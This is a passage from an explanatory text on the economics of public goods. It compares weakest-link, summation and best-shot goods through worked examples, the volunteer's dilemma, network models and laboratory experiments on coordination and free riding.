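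The free-effort phase in Texas was also a very generous temporary bonus, but its effect vanished when the cost returned. The Texas groups were about four times as large. Even when 96 per cent of players choose 7, a group of fifteen will often include someone who chooses less, so its members may never have relied on one another to choose 7 and been right.

Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, avoided this problem by starting with small groups and slowly adding people who knew the group's history. His grown groups coordinated better than groups that started large. One reason may be that when a ninth person joins eight who have chosen 7 many times, the eight have little reason to doubt one another. Each needs only to think the newcomer is more likely than not to choose 7 too, and the newcomer has seen the group's record. Riedl and colleagues describe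 the gains as real but incomplete. Grown groups of up to nine usually stayed above the lowest effort but rarely reached the highest, and about a third of the groups that grew to twelve reached it from time to time.

Although all players want the same outcome, communication and leadership reliably produce efficient coordination only in very small groups, according to Riedl and colleagues, and the results are mixed in somewhat larger ones. Gärtner and colleagues mention an experiment in which up to nine successive generations of players each played ten rounds and then passed on advice to the next. Most groups still failed to coordinate efficiently, except in one version where the experimenters had manipulated the advice. A player who expects the others to keep their promises to choose 7 has an interest in keeping his own, but after hearing fourteen such promises he still has much the same worry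 that one of them will be broken.

Letting players choose their partners has had the strongest effect. In a second version of the Maastricht experiment, each player chose an effort level and proposed links to other players, and a link formed only if both players proposed it. A player's benefit depended on the lowest effort among his own partners. His payoff shrank in proportion to the number of players he wasn't linked to, which gave him a reason to keep partners.

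Excluding a low contributor still often raised a player's earnings. Suppose seven members of a group of eight choose 7 and one chooses 1. A high contributor linked to all the others earns 10 points. If he drops the low contributor, he earns six-sevenths of 130, or about 111.

Nine of the ten groups of eight reached a minimum of 7 within ten rounds, and average effort in the tenth group stayed at 6 or above from then on. Groups of 24 also reached the efficient outcome. Players almost never excluded anyone whose effort was at least as high as their own, but they excluded the lowest contributor among their partners 39 per cent of the time. Most low contributors who lost a link raised their effort and asked to be let back in. By the later rounds almost everyone was linked to everyone else, and players no longer needed to exclude anyone.

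The later journal version of the study, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), reports that choosing partners also raises efficiency when exclusion makes no material difference to the person excluded, so the threat of losing money is not the whole explanation. This suggests that the choice matters partly because it protects high contributors, who risk less by choosing 7 if they know they can drop anyone who doesn't. *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result from a game in which players could leave groups, groups could merge, and larger groups were more productive. Large, efficient groups became dominant in most of the experimental communities.

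But a group that can exclude low contributors no longer has a pure public good. The Maastricht players could prevent a neighbour's low effort from harming them and exclude him from their benefits. A landowner on Anarchia can do neither unless he builds a dyke around his own land. These experiments therefore apply more to research teams or trading partners, who can stop dealing with each other, than to people who live behind the same dyke.

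### When costs are private

Participants in these experiments knew one another's payoffs. Outside the laboratory, contributors may also be unsure how much the others are able to contribute. Barbieri and Malueg found that even the best equilibrium is inefficient under this uncertainty, and they used a model to show how large the loss can be.

Each contributor has a constant cost per unit, c, which only he knows. Suppose he gives an amount g, and that contributors with lower costs give more. His last unit raises the minimum only if everyone else gives at least as much as he does, which means that everyone else's cost is no higher than his. Call the probability of this H(c). He gives until the value of the last unit, multiplied by the chance that it counts, equals its cost:

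H(c) × (value of one more unit at g) = c

Barbieri and Malueg work through a case in which an amount G is worth G − G²/2 to each person, so one more unit is worth 1 − G. Costs lie between 0 and 1, and the probability of a cost below c is the square root of c, so half of all contributors have a cost below 0.25. Someone whose cost is 0.25 would like the level to be 0.75. But if there is one other contributor, his last unit has only a 50 per cent chance of counting, so he solves (1 − g)/2 = 0.25 and gives 0.5. The pair produce one-third of a unit on average, compared with half a unit in their best equilibrium if they had known each other's costs.

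With a third contributor drawn from the same distribution, provision falls to zero. The chance that both of the others have costs below c is √c × √c, or c. The condition becomes c(1 − g) = c, so anyone with a positive cost gives nothing. If costs were known, the three would average 0.4 in their best equilibrium. The example is extreme because the highest possible cost equals the value of the first unit, but it shows that uncertainty about other people's costs can prevent a weakest-link good from being provided even when no contributor is mistaken or selfish.

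In theory, communication works well for weakest-link goods. If contributors can state their exact costs before they contribute, honesty is an equilibrium, and everyone then gives the amount that the person with the highest cost prefers. That person has no reason to lie, because overstating his cost would get him less of the good than he wants, and understating it might make him contribute more than he wants. The others want at least as much of the good as he does, so they gain nothing by exaggerating their costs.

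Vaguer messages can fail. In another of their examples, each of two contributors can say only whether his costs are likely to be low or high. Each has a reason to say "low", because the other will then contribute more, so neither can take the other's message at face value. The model also assumes that people settle on the best equilibrium once they have spoken. The large groups in Texas knew all the relevant costs from the start and still ended up near the worst equilibrium.

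### What remains of Hirshleifer's prediction

Hirshleifer was right about the incentives. No player in Texas could earn more by choosing 1 while the rest chose 7, and fixed pairs usually reached the highest equilibrium, as he would have predicted. His mistake was to assume that the absence of free riding determines how much people supply. Larger groups that cannot talk or choose their members usually fall short of the highest equilibrium, and the result can be worse than ordinary free riding. In the standard example, free riding on a summation good loses each contributor about 2 per cent of the possible net gain, whereas each owner on Anarchia loses 44 per cent when the group settles at a height of 2 instead of 6.

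His argument, which assumes that people contribute in turn, may still hold for some real goods. The Texas students had to spend their effort afresh in every round, whereas a dyke remains standing and the neighbours can see it. An owner who goes straight from 2 to 6 risks losing 16 if the others stay where they are, but one who adds a single unit and waits for the others to follow risks only 2.5. Neighbours piling sandbags along a river can proceed this way and see at once who has stopped. Where people must commit most of their effort before they can see what others have done, the Texas result is the better guide.

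## Best-shot goods: why one contributor provides and the rest do not

Suppose the five contributors in the standard example are countries that could each build a system for deflecting asteroids, and only the best system matters. The benefit to each is still 12X − X²/2 and the cost x²/2, but X is now the largest of the five contributions. An owner on Anarchia gains nothing by building higher than his lowest neighbour, whereas a country here gains nothing by building a system worse than someone else's. Once one country has built a good enough system, the others have no reason to build anything.

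### The best response

Write M for the largest contribution among the other four. A contributor that gives M or less adds nothing to the good, so unless it is going to exceed M, it should give nothing at all. It then has a net gain of 12M − M²/2. If it does exceed M, its own contribution sets the level, and its net gain is 12x − x², as it is for the lowest contributor on Anarchia. This is largest when x is 6, where it comes to 36. The contributor does equally well by providing 6 and by giving nothing if

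12M − M²/2 = 36

which happens when M is about 3.5. Its best response is therefore to give 6 if the largest contribution among the others is below 3.5, and nothing if it is above 3.5.

The threshold is well below the 6 units that the contributor would choose for itself. If another country has provided 4, the contributor gets a net gain of 40 by using those units, compared with 36 if it pays for 6 of its own. Under summation, it would add 4 units to a total of 4 from the others. It cannot top up a best-shot good this way. To raise the level from 4 to 6, it would have to pay 18 for all six units, and the first four would duplicate what already exists.

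### One provider and four free riders

In equilibrium, one contributor gives 6 and the other four give nothing. Giving 6 is the provider's best response when nobody else contributes, and giving nothing is the others' best response because 6 is above their threshold. Two providers cannot be an equilibrium, because either could stop and save the cost without reducing the good. Having no provider is not an equilibrium either, because anyone could gain 36 by stepping in. Any of the five can be the provider, so there are five equilibria of this kind.

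The good is worth 54 to each contributor. The provider pays 18 for it and nets 36, while each free rider gets the full 54. Everyone would therefore rather free ride, but the provider cannot do so just by stopping. If it stopped while the others still gave nothing, the good would not be provided and its payoff would fall from 36 to zero.

The efficient level also requires only one provider, since a second contribution would add to the cost and not to the good. With one provider, the group's total net gain is

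5(12X − X²/2) − X²/2 = 60X − 3X²

which is largest when X is 10. The four free riders would give nothing in the efficient arrangement too, so the inefficiency lies entirely in how much the provider gives. At 6, a little more of the good costs the provider 6 per unit and brings it a benefit of 6 per unit, and it stops there, although the same addition would bring the others a benefit of 24 per unit between them. If it went on to 10, its own net gain would fall from 36 to 20 and each of the others' would rise from 54 to 70. The four would gain 64 in total from a change that costs the provider 16, so they could easily afford to compensate it if they could agree on how to share the cost.

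### How the three rules compare

Hirshleifer's ordering holds in the standard example, provided the owners on Anarchia reach their highest equilibrium.

| | Weakest-link | Summation | Best-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary level | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Efficient level | 6 | 11.5 | 10 |
| Share of the efficient level supplied | 100% | 87% | 60% |
| Group's net gain at the voluntary level | 180 | 340 | 252 |
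| Group's net gain at the efficient level | 180 | 346 | 300 |
| Share of the possible net gain lost | 0% | 2% | 16% |

The voluntary level is 6 under both the weakest-link and the best-shot rules because in both cases a contributor weighs the full cost of its effort against only its own benefit. The efficient level is higher for the best-shot good because each unit requires effort from only one contributor instead of five. The best-shot group therefore falls further short of the efficient level, but it is still better off than the group on Anarchia, with a total net gain of 252 against 180.

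The best-shot shortfall also grows with group size. The provider gives 6 however many people benefit, while the efficient level rises from 8 for two contributors to 10 for five and about 10.9 for ten. The share of the efficient level supplied falls from 75 per cent to 60 and then 55, and approaches 50 per cent in very large groups. Under summation, by contrast, ten contributors come closer to the efficient level than five do.

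However, the gap between the best-shot and summation rules depends on the rising costs in the standard example. If the cost per unit is constant, as Varian assumes, the two rules lead to the same outcome, whether agents choose for themselves or do what is best for the group.

The standard example shows why if its benefits stay the same but every unit costs 2, however much a contributor gives. The provider of a best-shot good stops where 12 − X = 2, at 10 units. Under summation, each contributor stops when the total reaches 10, so the group also provides 10 units, and the total cost is 20 whoever pays it. The efficient level under both rules is 11.6 units, where 5(12 − X) = 2, so both fall about 14 per cent short.

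When each additional unit costs more than the last, contributors under the summation rule can lower the total cost by dividing the work. In the standard example, ten units cost a total of 10 if five contributors produce two units each, but 50 if one contributor produces them all. Dividing the work saves nothing under the best-shot rule, because five contributions of two units provide only two units of the good. If every unit costs the same, dividing the work saves nothing under summation either.

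So Hirshleifer's claim that underprovision is worse for best-shot goods depends on rising marginal costs, at least when contributors are alike. He seems to have had such costs in mind, since he assumed them in his 1985 correction. Rising costs are more realistic for a single person who tires as the day goes on than for a large organisation that can hire more staff at the same wage. His claim about weakest-link goods depends less on this assumption. With a constant cost of 2 per unit, the highest weakest-link equilibrium and the efficient level are both 10.

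When contributors differ, the equivalence is less exact than Varian suggests. He takes it as obvious that the only contributor to a best-shot good will be the agent with the highest benefit relative to cost. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, find that a best-shot good with a constant cost per unit can have several equilibria, each with a different provider.

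Suppose two contributors have the benefits of the standard example, and a unit costs the first one 2 and the second one 3. Alone, the first would provide 10 units and the second 9. Under summation, the second contributor cannot remain the sole provider. If it gave 9 units, the first would add another, the second would cut back, and this would continue until the first provided everything. Under the best-shot rule, the first contributor cannot add to the second's 9 units. It can either accept them, for a net gain of 67.5, or pay for 10 of its own, for a net gain of 50. It accepts the 9, so the higher-cost contributor remains the provider. Best-shot provision can therefore be worse than summation even when costs are constant, but only if the higher-cost contributor provides.

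### Who can end up providing

Each contributor has a preferred amount, which it would provide if nobody else did, and a threshold. If someone else contributes more than that threshold, it would rather free ride. Cornes and Hartley's general condition is that a contributor can be the sole provider if its preferred amount is at least as high as everyone else's threshold. In the standard example, all five contributors have a preferred amount of 6 and a threshold of about 3.5, so any of them can be the sole provider.

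Now double the fifth contributor's cost, from x²/2 to x². A little more of the good costs it 2x per unit, so it stops where

12 − x = 2x

which gives a preferred amount of 4. This is above the others' threshold. If the fifth contributor provides 4, each of the others gets 40 for nothing and has no wish to pay for 6. The result is an equilibrium with the least suitable contributor as the provider. It leaves the group with a total net gain of 184, compared with 252 if one of the other four provides 6 and the fifth free rides.

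If the fifth contributor's cost triples instead, its preferred amount falls to 3. Each of the others would then get only 31.5, less than the 36 it could get by providing 6 itself, so one of them provides. The only equilibria left are those in which a lower-cost contributor provides. This happens once the fifth contributor's cost exceeds about 2.4 times that of the others.

A contributor with a moderate disadvantage therefore puts the group at more risk than one with a severe disadvantage, because the others will tolerate mediocre provision from the first but will replace the second as provider. A weak contributor harms a best-shot good only if it is the provider, whereas in the weakest-link case, tripling one contributor's cost halves the highest equilibrium.

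The wrong contributor may also provide the good because the efficient provider, usually the one with the lowest cost, has too little to gain. Suppose the fifth contributor can provide the good at half the others' cost but values it only a tenth as much. Its preferred amount is then 2 units, which is too low to satisfy the others, so one of them provides 6 units at a cost of 18. The fifth could have provided the same 6 units for 9. The same can happen under summation when costs are constant.

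Differences in income can also determine who provides. In an example from Cornes and Hartley, two players divide their incomes between private spending and a best-shot good, and each player's payoff is his private spending multiplied by the amount of the good. Each would spend half his income on the good if he were the only provider. If neither has more than twice the other's income, either can be the provider. Otherwise, only the richer player can, because he would rather provide the good himself than rely on the amount the poorer player would provide.

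One odd consequence is that a player who expects to provide the good can gain by giving money to the other player. Suppose both have an income of 8. The provider spends 4 on the good and keeps the other 4, for a payoff of 4 × 4 = 16, while the free rider gets 8 × 4 = 32. If the expected provider instead gives 4 units of income to the other player before the game, their incomes become 4 and 12, and the richer player is now the only possible provider. He spends 6 on the good. The payoffs are then 4 × 6 = 24 for the player who gave the money and 6 × 6 = 36 for the one who received it, so both are better off.

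### The advantage of moving first

When contributors to a weakest-link good move one after another, they reach its highest equilibrium. With a best-shot good, the order of moves determines who provides it, and moving early is an advantage.

Suppose the five countries again have equal costs but decide one after another. If nobody has contributed by the time the fifth decides, it will provide 6, because the alternative is to have nothing. The first four foresee this and give nothing. Each of them has a net gain of 54, and the fifth has 36. The game now has one equilibrium instead of the five it had when the countries decided simultaneously, but the amount provided is still 6, below the efficient level of 10.

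The order of moves matters more when costs differ. If the fifth country has double the cost of the others and moves last, it provides 4. The others foresee this and still provide nothing, because they prefer getting 4 for free to paying for 6 themselves. If the same country moves first, it provides nothing, and the last of the lower-cost countries provides 6. Varian therefore advises anyone who wants the most reliable system to let the agent with the lower benefit-cost ratio move first.

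An early mover does not always free ride. If the last country's cost is three times that of the others, it would provide only 3, so the fourth country would rather provide 6 itself. Varian finds the same for an agent that values the good much more than the agent who moves after it. Moving first does not hurt such an agent, since it can still choose whether to provide or wait. It provides because waiting would bring it too little.

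The advantage depends on the first mover being unable to change its mind. A country that announces it will build nothing gains only if the others believe it would stand by while an asteroid approached. If it has the money and rockets to act later, the others may wait too. For goods that take years to produce, waiting can do harm even if someone eventually provides them.

### The volunteer's dilemma

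Often people do not act in a set order, and no one is the obvious provider. For example, several neighbours smell gas, and one phone call would be enough, but none of them knows whether anyone else has called. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed the simplest game of this kind. Each of n people chooses whether to act. If at least one acts, everyone receives a benefit U, and each person who acts bears a cost K, which is smaller than U. If nobody acts, everyone gets nothing.

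Unlike many other social traps, this game has no choice that is best whatever the others do. A person should act if sure that nobody else will, but do nothing if sure that someone else will. With n people, the game has n equilibria in which one person acts and the rest do not. Diekmann (1993) points out that people usually cannot reach any of these without coordination, because people in identical positions cannot tell which of them should act.

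The game also has an equilibrium that treats everyone alike, in which each person acts with the same probability. Write q for the probability that a given person does nothing. Someone who acts gets U − K for certain. Someone who does nothing gets U unless all n − 1 of the others do nothing too, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. People are willing to leave the choice to chance only if both options are equally good:

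U − K = U(1 − qⁿ⁻¹)

This simplifies to

qⁿ⁻¹ = K/U

so q is the (n − 1)th root of K/U. The probability that nobody acts is qⁿ, or q times K/U. If acting costs one fifth of the benefit, K/U is 0.2, and the results are as follows.

| Group size | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 20 | 8% | 18% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

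A larger group contains more people who could act, but it is less likely that anyone will. In equilibrium, each person expects an 80 per cent chance that someone else will act, whatever the size of the group. If the chance were lower, everyone would prefer to act, and if it were higher, everyone would prefer to do nothing. In a group of two, each person therefore has an 80 per cent chance of acting, so the second person adds substantially to the chance that someone acts. In a group of a hundred, any ninety-nine members together provide the same 80 per cent chance, and the remaining member adds almost nothing. As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts therefore rises towards K/U, which is 20 per cent here and would be 50 per cent if acting cost half the benefit.

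This equilibrium also wastes effort. In a group of five, nobody acts 13 per cent of the time, exactly one person acts 33 per cent of the time, and two or more act about 53 per cent of the time. Each person's expected payoff is U − K, or 80 per cent of the benefit. Diekmann observes that a person could guarantee the same payoff by always acting. If only one person acted, he would still get 80 per cent of the benefit, but the other four would get all of it.

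One possible solution Diekmann considers is superrationality, the idea that people who reason alike should follow whatever rule would be best if everybody followed it. In a group of five with a cost of one fifth of the benefit, the best common rule is to act with a probability of about 55 per cent. The chance that nobody acts would then fall below 2 per cent, and each person could expect about 87 per cent of the benefit instead of 80. But the rule is not an equilibrium. If the other four follow it, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of them will act, so the fifth does better by doing nothing. Diekmann concludes that the game has a definitive solution only if the players can communicate freely.

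The probability that nobody volunteers rises with group size even when no effort is duplicated. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom 2012) studies a version in which people offer to act without knowing who else has offered, and only one of the volunteers has to do the work. If that volunteer is chosen at random and the cost is again one fifth of the benefit, the probability that nobody volunteers is about 1 per cent for two people and 4 per cent for five, and it approaches 7 per cent in large groups. The risk is smaller because a volunteer may not have to do the work, but it grows for the same reason as before.

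Diekmann linked his game to diffusion of responsibility, described by the social psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané in 1968, in which bystanders to an emergency fail to help because others could. The game's equilibrium gives a self-interested reason for this behaviour. It also predicts that in a larger group each person is less likely to act and the good is less likely to be provided. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025) reports that experiments support the first prediction but typically not the second.

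In the volunteer's dilemma, people contribute only if they doubt that anyone else will, and in a large group it is easy to assume that somebody already has. This is the reverse of the yes-or-no game for weakest-link goods, where people contribute only if they are confident that everyone else will.

### When a contribution reaches only the neighbours

Some goods benefit only the people near the provider. A town's fire brigade may also protect the next town, but not one across the country. *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game* (Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour, 2018) studies networks in which each member needs one unit of a good and provides it only if none of its neighbours does. In equilibrium, no two providers are neighbours, and everyone who does not provide has at least one neighbour who does.

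A network can therefore have several providers, and their number can vary widely between equilibria. If ten villages are each linked only to a central town, either the town provides a fire brigade for all of them or each village provides its own. In a random network of 20 members with four links each, Dall'Asta and colleagues found 128 equilibria, with between four and eight providers. Everyone has access to the good in all of them, but the most expensive costs twice as much as the cheapest. In general, the time that known methods need to find the cheapest equilibrium grows enormously with the size of the network. A planner can reduce the cost by trial and error, paying one more member to provide, letting the neighbours adjust, and usually keeping the change only if fewer providers are then needed.

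Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, find that adding a link to a network can lower overall welfare, because it gives people more access to a public good but weakens their incentive to contribute. Suppose two towns each have a library that serves three surrounding villages, and a new road makes the towns neighbours. Each town would now rather close its library and use the other's. If one does, its three villages are too far from the remaining library and each have to build one. The district then pays for four libraries instead of two, although everyone already had access to a library before the road opened.

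## Who provides a best-shot good: the experiments

In theory, if nobody else has provided any of a best-shot good, the last person to decide pays for all of it. Real people might refuse out of resentment, even though they would then go without the good too, and those who decide earlier might feel uneasy about leaving someone else to pay. Economists have tested the theory in experiments.

### Three rules and two players

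Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) wanted to explain why people free ride far less than standard theory predicts. They thought one reason might be that contributions do not always add up. To test this, they had people contribute under all three composition functions, both in turn and by sealed bid, where nobody sees the others' choices before choosing.

*Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) gives the payoffs from a later version of the best-shot game. The first unit of the good is worth $1.00 to each of two players, and each further unit is worth 5 cents less than the one before. Each unit costs its provider 82 cents. A player acting alone buys four units, because the fourth is worth 85 cents to him and the fifth only 80. Four units are worth $3.70 and cost $3.28, so a sole provider nets 42 cents, while a free rider gets the full $3.70.

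The table applies these payoffs to each rule, assuming that the players care only about their own earnings and that the second player sees what the first did.

| | Weakest-link | Summation | Best-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player gives | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Second player gives | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Amount of the good | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Efficient amount | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| First player's net gain | $0.42 | $3.70 | $3.70 |
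| Second player's net gain | $0.42 | $0.42 | $0.42 |

Under the weakest-link rule, the second player matches the first up to four units, so the first gives four. Under the other two rules, the first player gives nothing because he can count on the second to buy four units. Four units are efficient for the weakest-link good, but a best-shot pair would do better with twelve. With four, the best-shot pair nets a total of $4.12 out of a possible $7.56.

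Harrison and Hirshleifer's results strongly confirmed the predictions under all three rules when people contributed in turn. With sealed bids, players moved only part of the way towards the predicted outcomes. A theoretical explanation is that a player who moves second can see whether there is a contribution to match or a gap to fill, while a player making a sealed bid has to guess.

The weakest-link result supports Hirshleifer's argument that people who contribute in turn will reach the highest equilibrium. It doesn't contradict the collapse of the Texas groups, which were much larger and whose members had to choose simultaneously.

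### Why second players put up with free riding

The best-shot result may have depended on what the players knew about each other's payoffs. Duffy and Feltovich point out in *Does observation of others affect learning in strategic environments?* that Harrison and Hirshleifer did not explicitly tell the players that they had the same payoffs. A player earning 42 cents may have accepted this only because he didn't know that the other was earning $3.70.

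Prasnikar and Roth (1992), in *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy*, ran the game again under two conditions. In one, both players knew they had the same payoff table, and in the other, each knew only their own payoffs. Everyone played ten games in the same position, each against a different opponent, so nobody could reward or punish an opponent in a later game.

By the tenth round, the most common outcome in both conditions was the predicted one, where the first player gives nothing and the second gives four. Players moved toward it faster when they knew each other's payoffs. Every first player in that condition had learned to give nothing before the tenth round, but some in the other condition had not. Free riding was more common with full information, perhaps because a first player who knows the other's payoffs can work out that the other will buy four units. If second players had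 been tolerating free riding because they didn't know the first players' payoffs, full information should have made them more likely to refuse.

Prasnikar and Roth compared this game with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so the proposer should claim almost everything.

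In practice, the most common proposal in an ultimatum game is an equal split, and responders are likely to reject offers below 30 per cent, according to *What Makes an Allocation Fair?* (Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund, 2002). Proposals change little with experience. In experiments that Roth and Erev describe from Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States, proposers most often claimed half the money in the first round, and by the tenth their most common claims were still only 50 to 60 per cent.

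Refusing costs about the same in the two games, relative to what the other player loses. A responder who rejects $1 out of $10 deprives the proposer of $9. The second player in the best-shot game can give up 42 cents to deprive the first of $3.70, also a ratio of about nine to one. If people simply disliked very unequal outcomes, they should refuse about as often in both games.

Prasnikar and Roth also used a market game in which several buyers, usually nine, bid for one object worth the same to each of them. In theory the seller gets nearly all the gains. The markets in all four countries had reached that outcome by the tenth round, so people do not resist every arrangement that gives one person almost everything.

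Prasnikar and Roth's explanation is based on what happens to a first player who is slightly less selfish. In the ultimatum game, the responder is more likely to accept a larger offer, so generosity raises the proposer's expected earnings, up to a point. Suppose instead that the first player in the best-shot game provides one unit. The second player can now have $1.00 for nothing, or buy four units and net 42 cents. He takes the dollar, and the first player nets 18 cents instead of the $3.70 he would have earned by providing nothing. Providing two or three units is also worse for the first player than providing either none or four.

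People may learn this from experience rather than by reasoning. Roth and Erev simulated players who become more likely to repeat a choice the more it has earned them. These players quickly reached the predicted outcomes in the best-shot and market games, but not in the ultimatum game. In the best-shot game, a first player who tries different contributions will soon find that giving nothing earns the most, as long as second players usually respond by providing the good.

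### Watching other people play

Duffy and Feltovich tested whether people learn faster when they can also see how others fare. They had 76 students at the University of Pittsburgh play 30 rounds of the best-shot game with changing partners. After each round, some students saw the choices and earnings of another randomly chosen pair.

Watching made little difference. Without it, the first players' average contribution fell from 3.9 units in the first five rounds to 1.1 in the last five. With it, the average fell from 3.1 to 0.9. The difference between the two conditions was statistically significant only in the first five rounds.

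In the ultimatum game, by contrast, watching others moved play away from the theoretical prediction. In the last five rounds, proposers who could watch other pairs claimed an average of $5.27 out of $10, compared with $6.36 for those who could not. So more information does not always make people act more like the self-interested players in the theory.

Second players in the best-shot game did not fully accept free riding. When the first player gave nothing, second players gave about three units on average in the early rounds. This average then fell slightly instead of rising towards the four units that would have earned them the most. Duffy and Feltovich suggest that some may have been trying to build a tough reputation. Changing partners makes this less rewarding, since most of the benefit of teaching a first player not to free ride goes to whoever meets him next.

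### The same payoffs under two rules

These experiments do not establish whether the best-shot rule itself makes people tolerate free riding. The clearest evidence comes from Andreoni and colleagues, who used the same payoff table for a summation good and a best-shot good. Each unit costs 10 cents. On their own, the first player would buy nine units and the second would buy eight.

If the players move in turn and care only about money, the outcome should be the same under both rules. The first player gives nothing and earns $1.14, and the second buys eight units and earns 35 cents. The researchers added a version of the summation game in which both players chose simultaneously. In that version, the first player should buy all nine units, because he wants more of the good than the second does and cannot commit to giving nothing.

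They ran these three games with 126 students at the University of Wisconsin, 42 in each. Everyone played 14 rounds and met the same partner no more than twice. The table gives results for the last five rounds.

| | Summation, simultaneous | Summation, in turn | Best-shot, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player's average contribution | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Second player's average contribution | 3.3 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
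| Average amount of the good | 7.2 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Games with the predicted outcome | 1% | 17% | 61% |

In the summation game, the players shared the cost fairly evenly, whatever the order of moves, but in the best-shot game the second player usually paid for everything. Moving first was an advantage in the best-shot game, as theory predicts, but much less of one in the summation game.

The difference came mainly from the second players. In the first five rounds, first players gave similar amounts in the two sequential games, 4.1 units on average under summation and 3.7 under best-shot. But over the whole experiment, when the first player gave nothing, the second player also gave nothing 31 per cent of the time under summation and only 11 per cent under best-shot. In both games, this refusal cost the second player 35 cents and the first player $1.14.

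The two games differ in what the first player could have done instead. Under summation, he could have bought four units and left the other four to the second player. They would then have earned about 74 and 75 cents, more than double what the second player actually earned. Under the best-shot rule, four units from each produce only four units of the good. If both players buy eight, their earnings are almost equal, but the second player still gets only 35 cents and the first player's money is wasted.

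Andreoni and colleagues conclude that predictions based on self-interest tend to fail when the predicted outcome is unequal and another outcome would be both more equal and better for the worse-off player. Second players seem to judge a free rider partly by the alternatives he passed up. Giving nothing looks like an avoidable insult when the cost could have been shared, but less so in the best-shot game, where someone has to pay for the whole good.

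This complicates Prasnikar and Roth's explanation. In the summation game, too, the second player has less reason to contribute when the first gives more, so a purely self-interested first player should free ride in both games. But first players in the sequential summation game could on average earn more by giving something, because second players often punished those who gave little. Explaining first players' behaviour by their incentives therefore requires knowing how second players will respond, which depends partly on what second players consider fair.

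A few first players in the best-shot game tried to be fair. One alternated between buying nothing and buying nine units to share the burden over time. Taking turns can spread the cost of a best-shot good without duplication, but because partners changed, no particular opponent could rely on it. Two others settled on giving one unit as a gesture, which cost 10 cents and added nothing to the good if the second player still bought eight. Two more bought nine units in most rounds because they wrongly thought that moving first put them at a disadvantage. Their opponents then gave nothing, so these two never discovered that they could have free ridden.

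The best-shot rule had a much larger effect on who paid for the good than on how much of it was provided. In the last five rounds, average provision was about seven units in all three games, less than half the efficient amount of 17. Hirshleifer's claim that underprovision is worse for best-shot goods depends on rising costs, so these games, in which every unit cost the same, do not refute it.

### Penalising the lowest contributor

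In pairs, the order of moves largely determines who provides the good, but in *Excludability* (Croson, Fatas and colleagues, 2015), students in teams of four chose simultaneously. The 272 economics students at the University of Valencia stayed in the same teams for ten rounds and then, unexpectedly, for ten more. Each player kept what they did not contribute and received twice the team's output. Depending on the version, output was the average, the minimum or the maximum of the four contributions. The average works like a sum because every contribution counts equally.

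Suppose each of four players starts with 10 units of money. Under the average rule, each unit a player gives returns only half a unit to that player, so a self-interested player gives nothing. Under the minimum rule, any common contribution from 0 to 10 is an equilibrium. Under the maximum rule, one player giving all 10 and the rest giving nothing is an equilibrium. The provider then ends up with 20 and the other three with 30 each, for a total of 110, which is the highest the team can reach.

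In some teams, whoever gave least received nothing from the team's output unless all four members gave the same amount. With this added rule, contributions rose almost immediately to the full amount under both the average and the maximum rules.

Under the maximum rule, however, it is wasteful for everyone to contribute fully. If all four players give 10, each ends up with 20 and the total is 80 instead of 110. Three of the four contributions add nothing to the public good and only protect the players who made them from exclusion.

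The same penalty was much less effective under the minimum rule. A team could deny its lowest contributor any benefit, but his low contribution still determined the output for everyone else. Some high contributors quickly reduced their contributions, and the team became stuck at a low level. Contributions rose substantially only when the excluded player's share went to the other members. In the Maastricht experiment, exclusion had a stronger effect because a player who dropped a low contributor no longer depended on his effort.

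### Volunteers in larger groups

Volunteers usually don't move in a set order or face a penalty for doing nothing. In the theory of the volunteer's dilemma, people in larger groups volunteer less, and the chance that nobody volunteers rises. Both predictions hold under a range of changes to the game, and Ginzburg cites Battaglini and Palfrey (2025) among the analyses that derive them. He reports that people in larger groups do volunteer less in experiments, but the chance that nobody volunteers does not reliably rise.

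An example suggests why the prediction about groups is fragile. When acting costs one fifth of the benefit, each member of a pair volunteers 80 per cent of the time in equilibrium, so the pair has at least one volunteer 96 per cent of the time. The table compares the predicted rate at which each member of a larger group volunteers with the rate needed for the group to match the pair's 96 per cent.

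| Group size | Predicted chance that a given person acts | Chance needed to match a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 47% |
| 10 | 16% | 28% |
| 20 | 8% | 15% |

Suppose each member of a group of ten volunteers 30 per cent of the time. That is well below the pair's 80 per cent, as predicted, but the group is slightly more likely than the pair to have a volunteer. Volunteering above the equilibrium rate can therefore reverse the predicted effect of group size on whether anyone volunteers, even when individuals still volunteer less in larger groups. Some people may volunteer more often than the equilibrium predicts because they get satisfaction from helping or underestimate how likely others are to act.

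The prediction about groups can also fail in theory if volunteering does not always succeed. In Ginzburg's own model, voters search for a fact that would help them decide how to vote. More effort makes a voter more likely to find it, and anyone who finds it shares it through a social network. As voters become better connected, each searches less because someone else may find the fact, but each has more people who could pass it on.

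Which effect is stronger depends on how hard the fact is to find. When a fact is easy to find, the first hour of searching is the most productive, and a voter will skip it only if someone else is very likely to find the fact. When a fact is hard to find, the first hour achieves little, so a voter may stop early even if there is a good chance that nobody will find it. Greater connectivity therefore makes voters better informed about easy facts and worse informed about hard ones. In Ginzburg's examples, they may be more likely to learn how a politician voted, but less likely to learn whether he is corrupt.

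## Goods between the extremes

In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) argue that few of the problems that countries face together depend only on the smallest or the largest contribution. One of their examples is a crop pest that several countries fight. The country that does least lets the most insects breed, but extra spraying elsewhere still kills some. Their other example is polio, which had two vaccines, Salk's inactivated one and Sabin's oral one, and the second-best vaccine still did some good.

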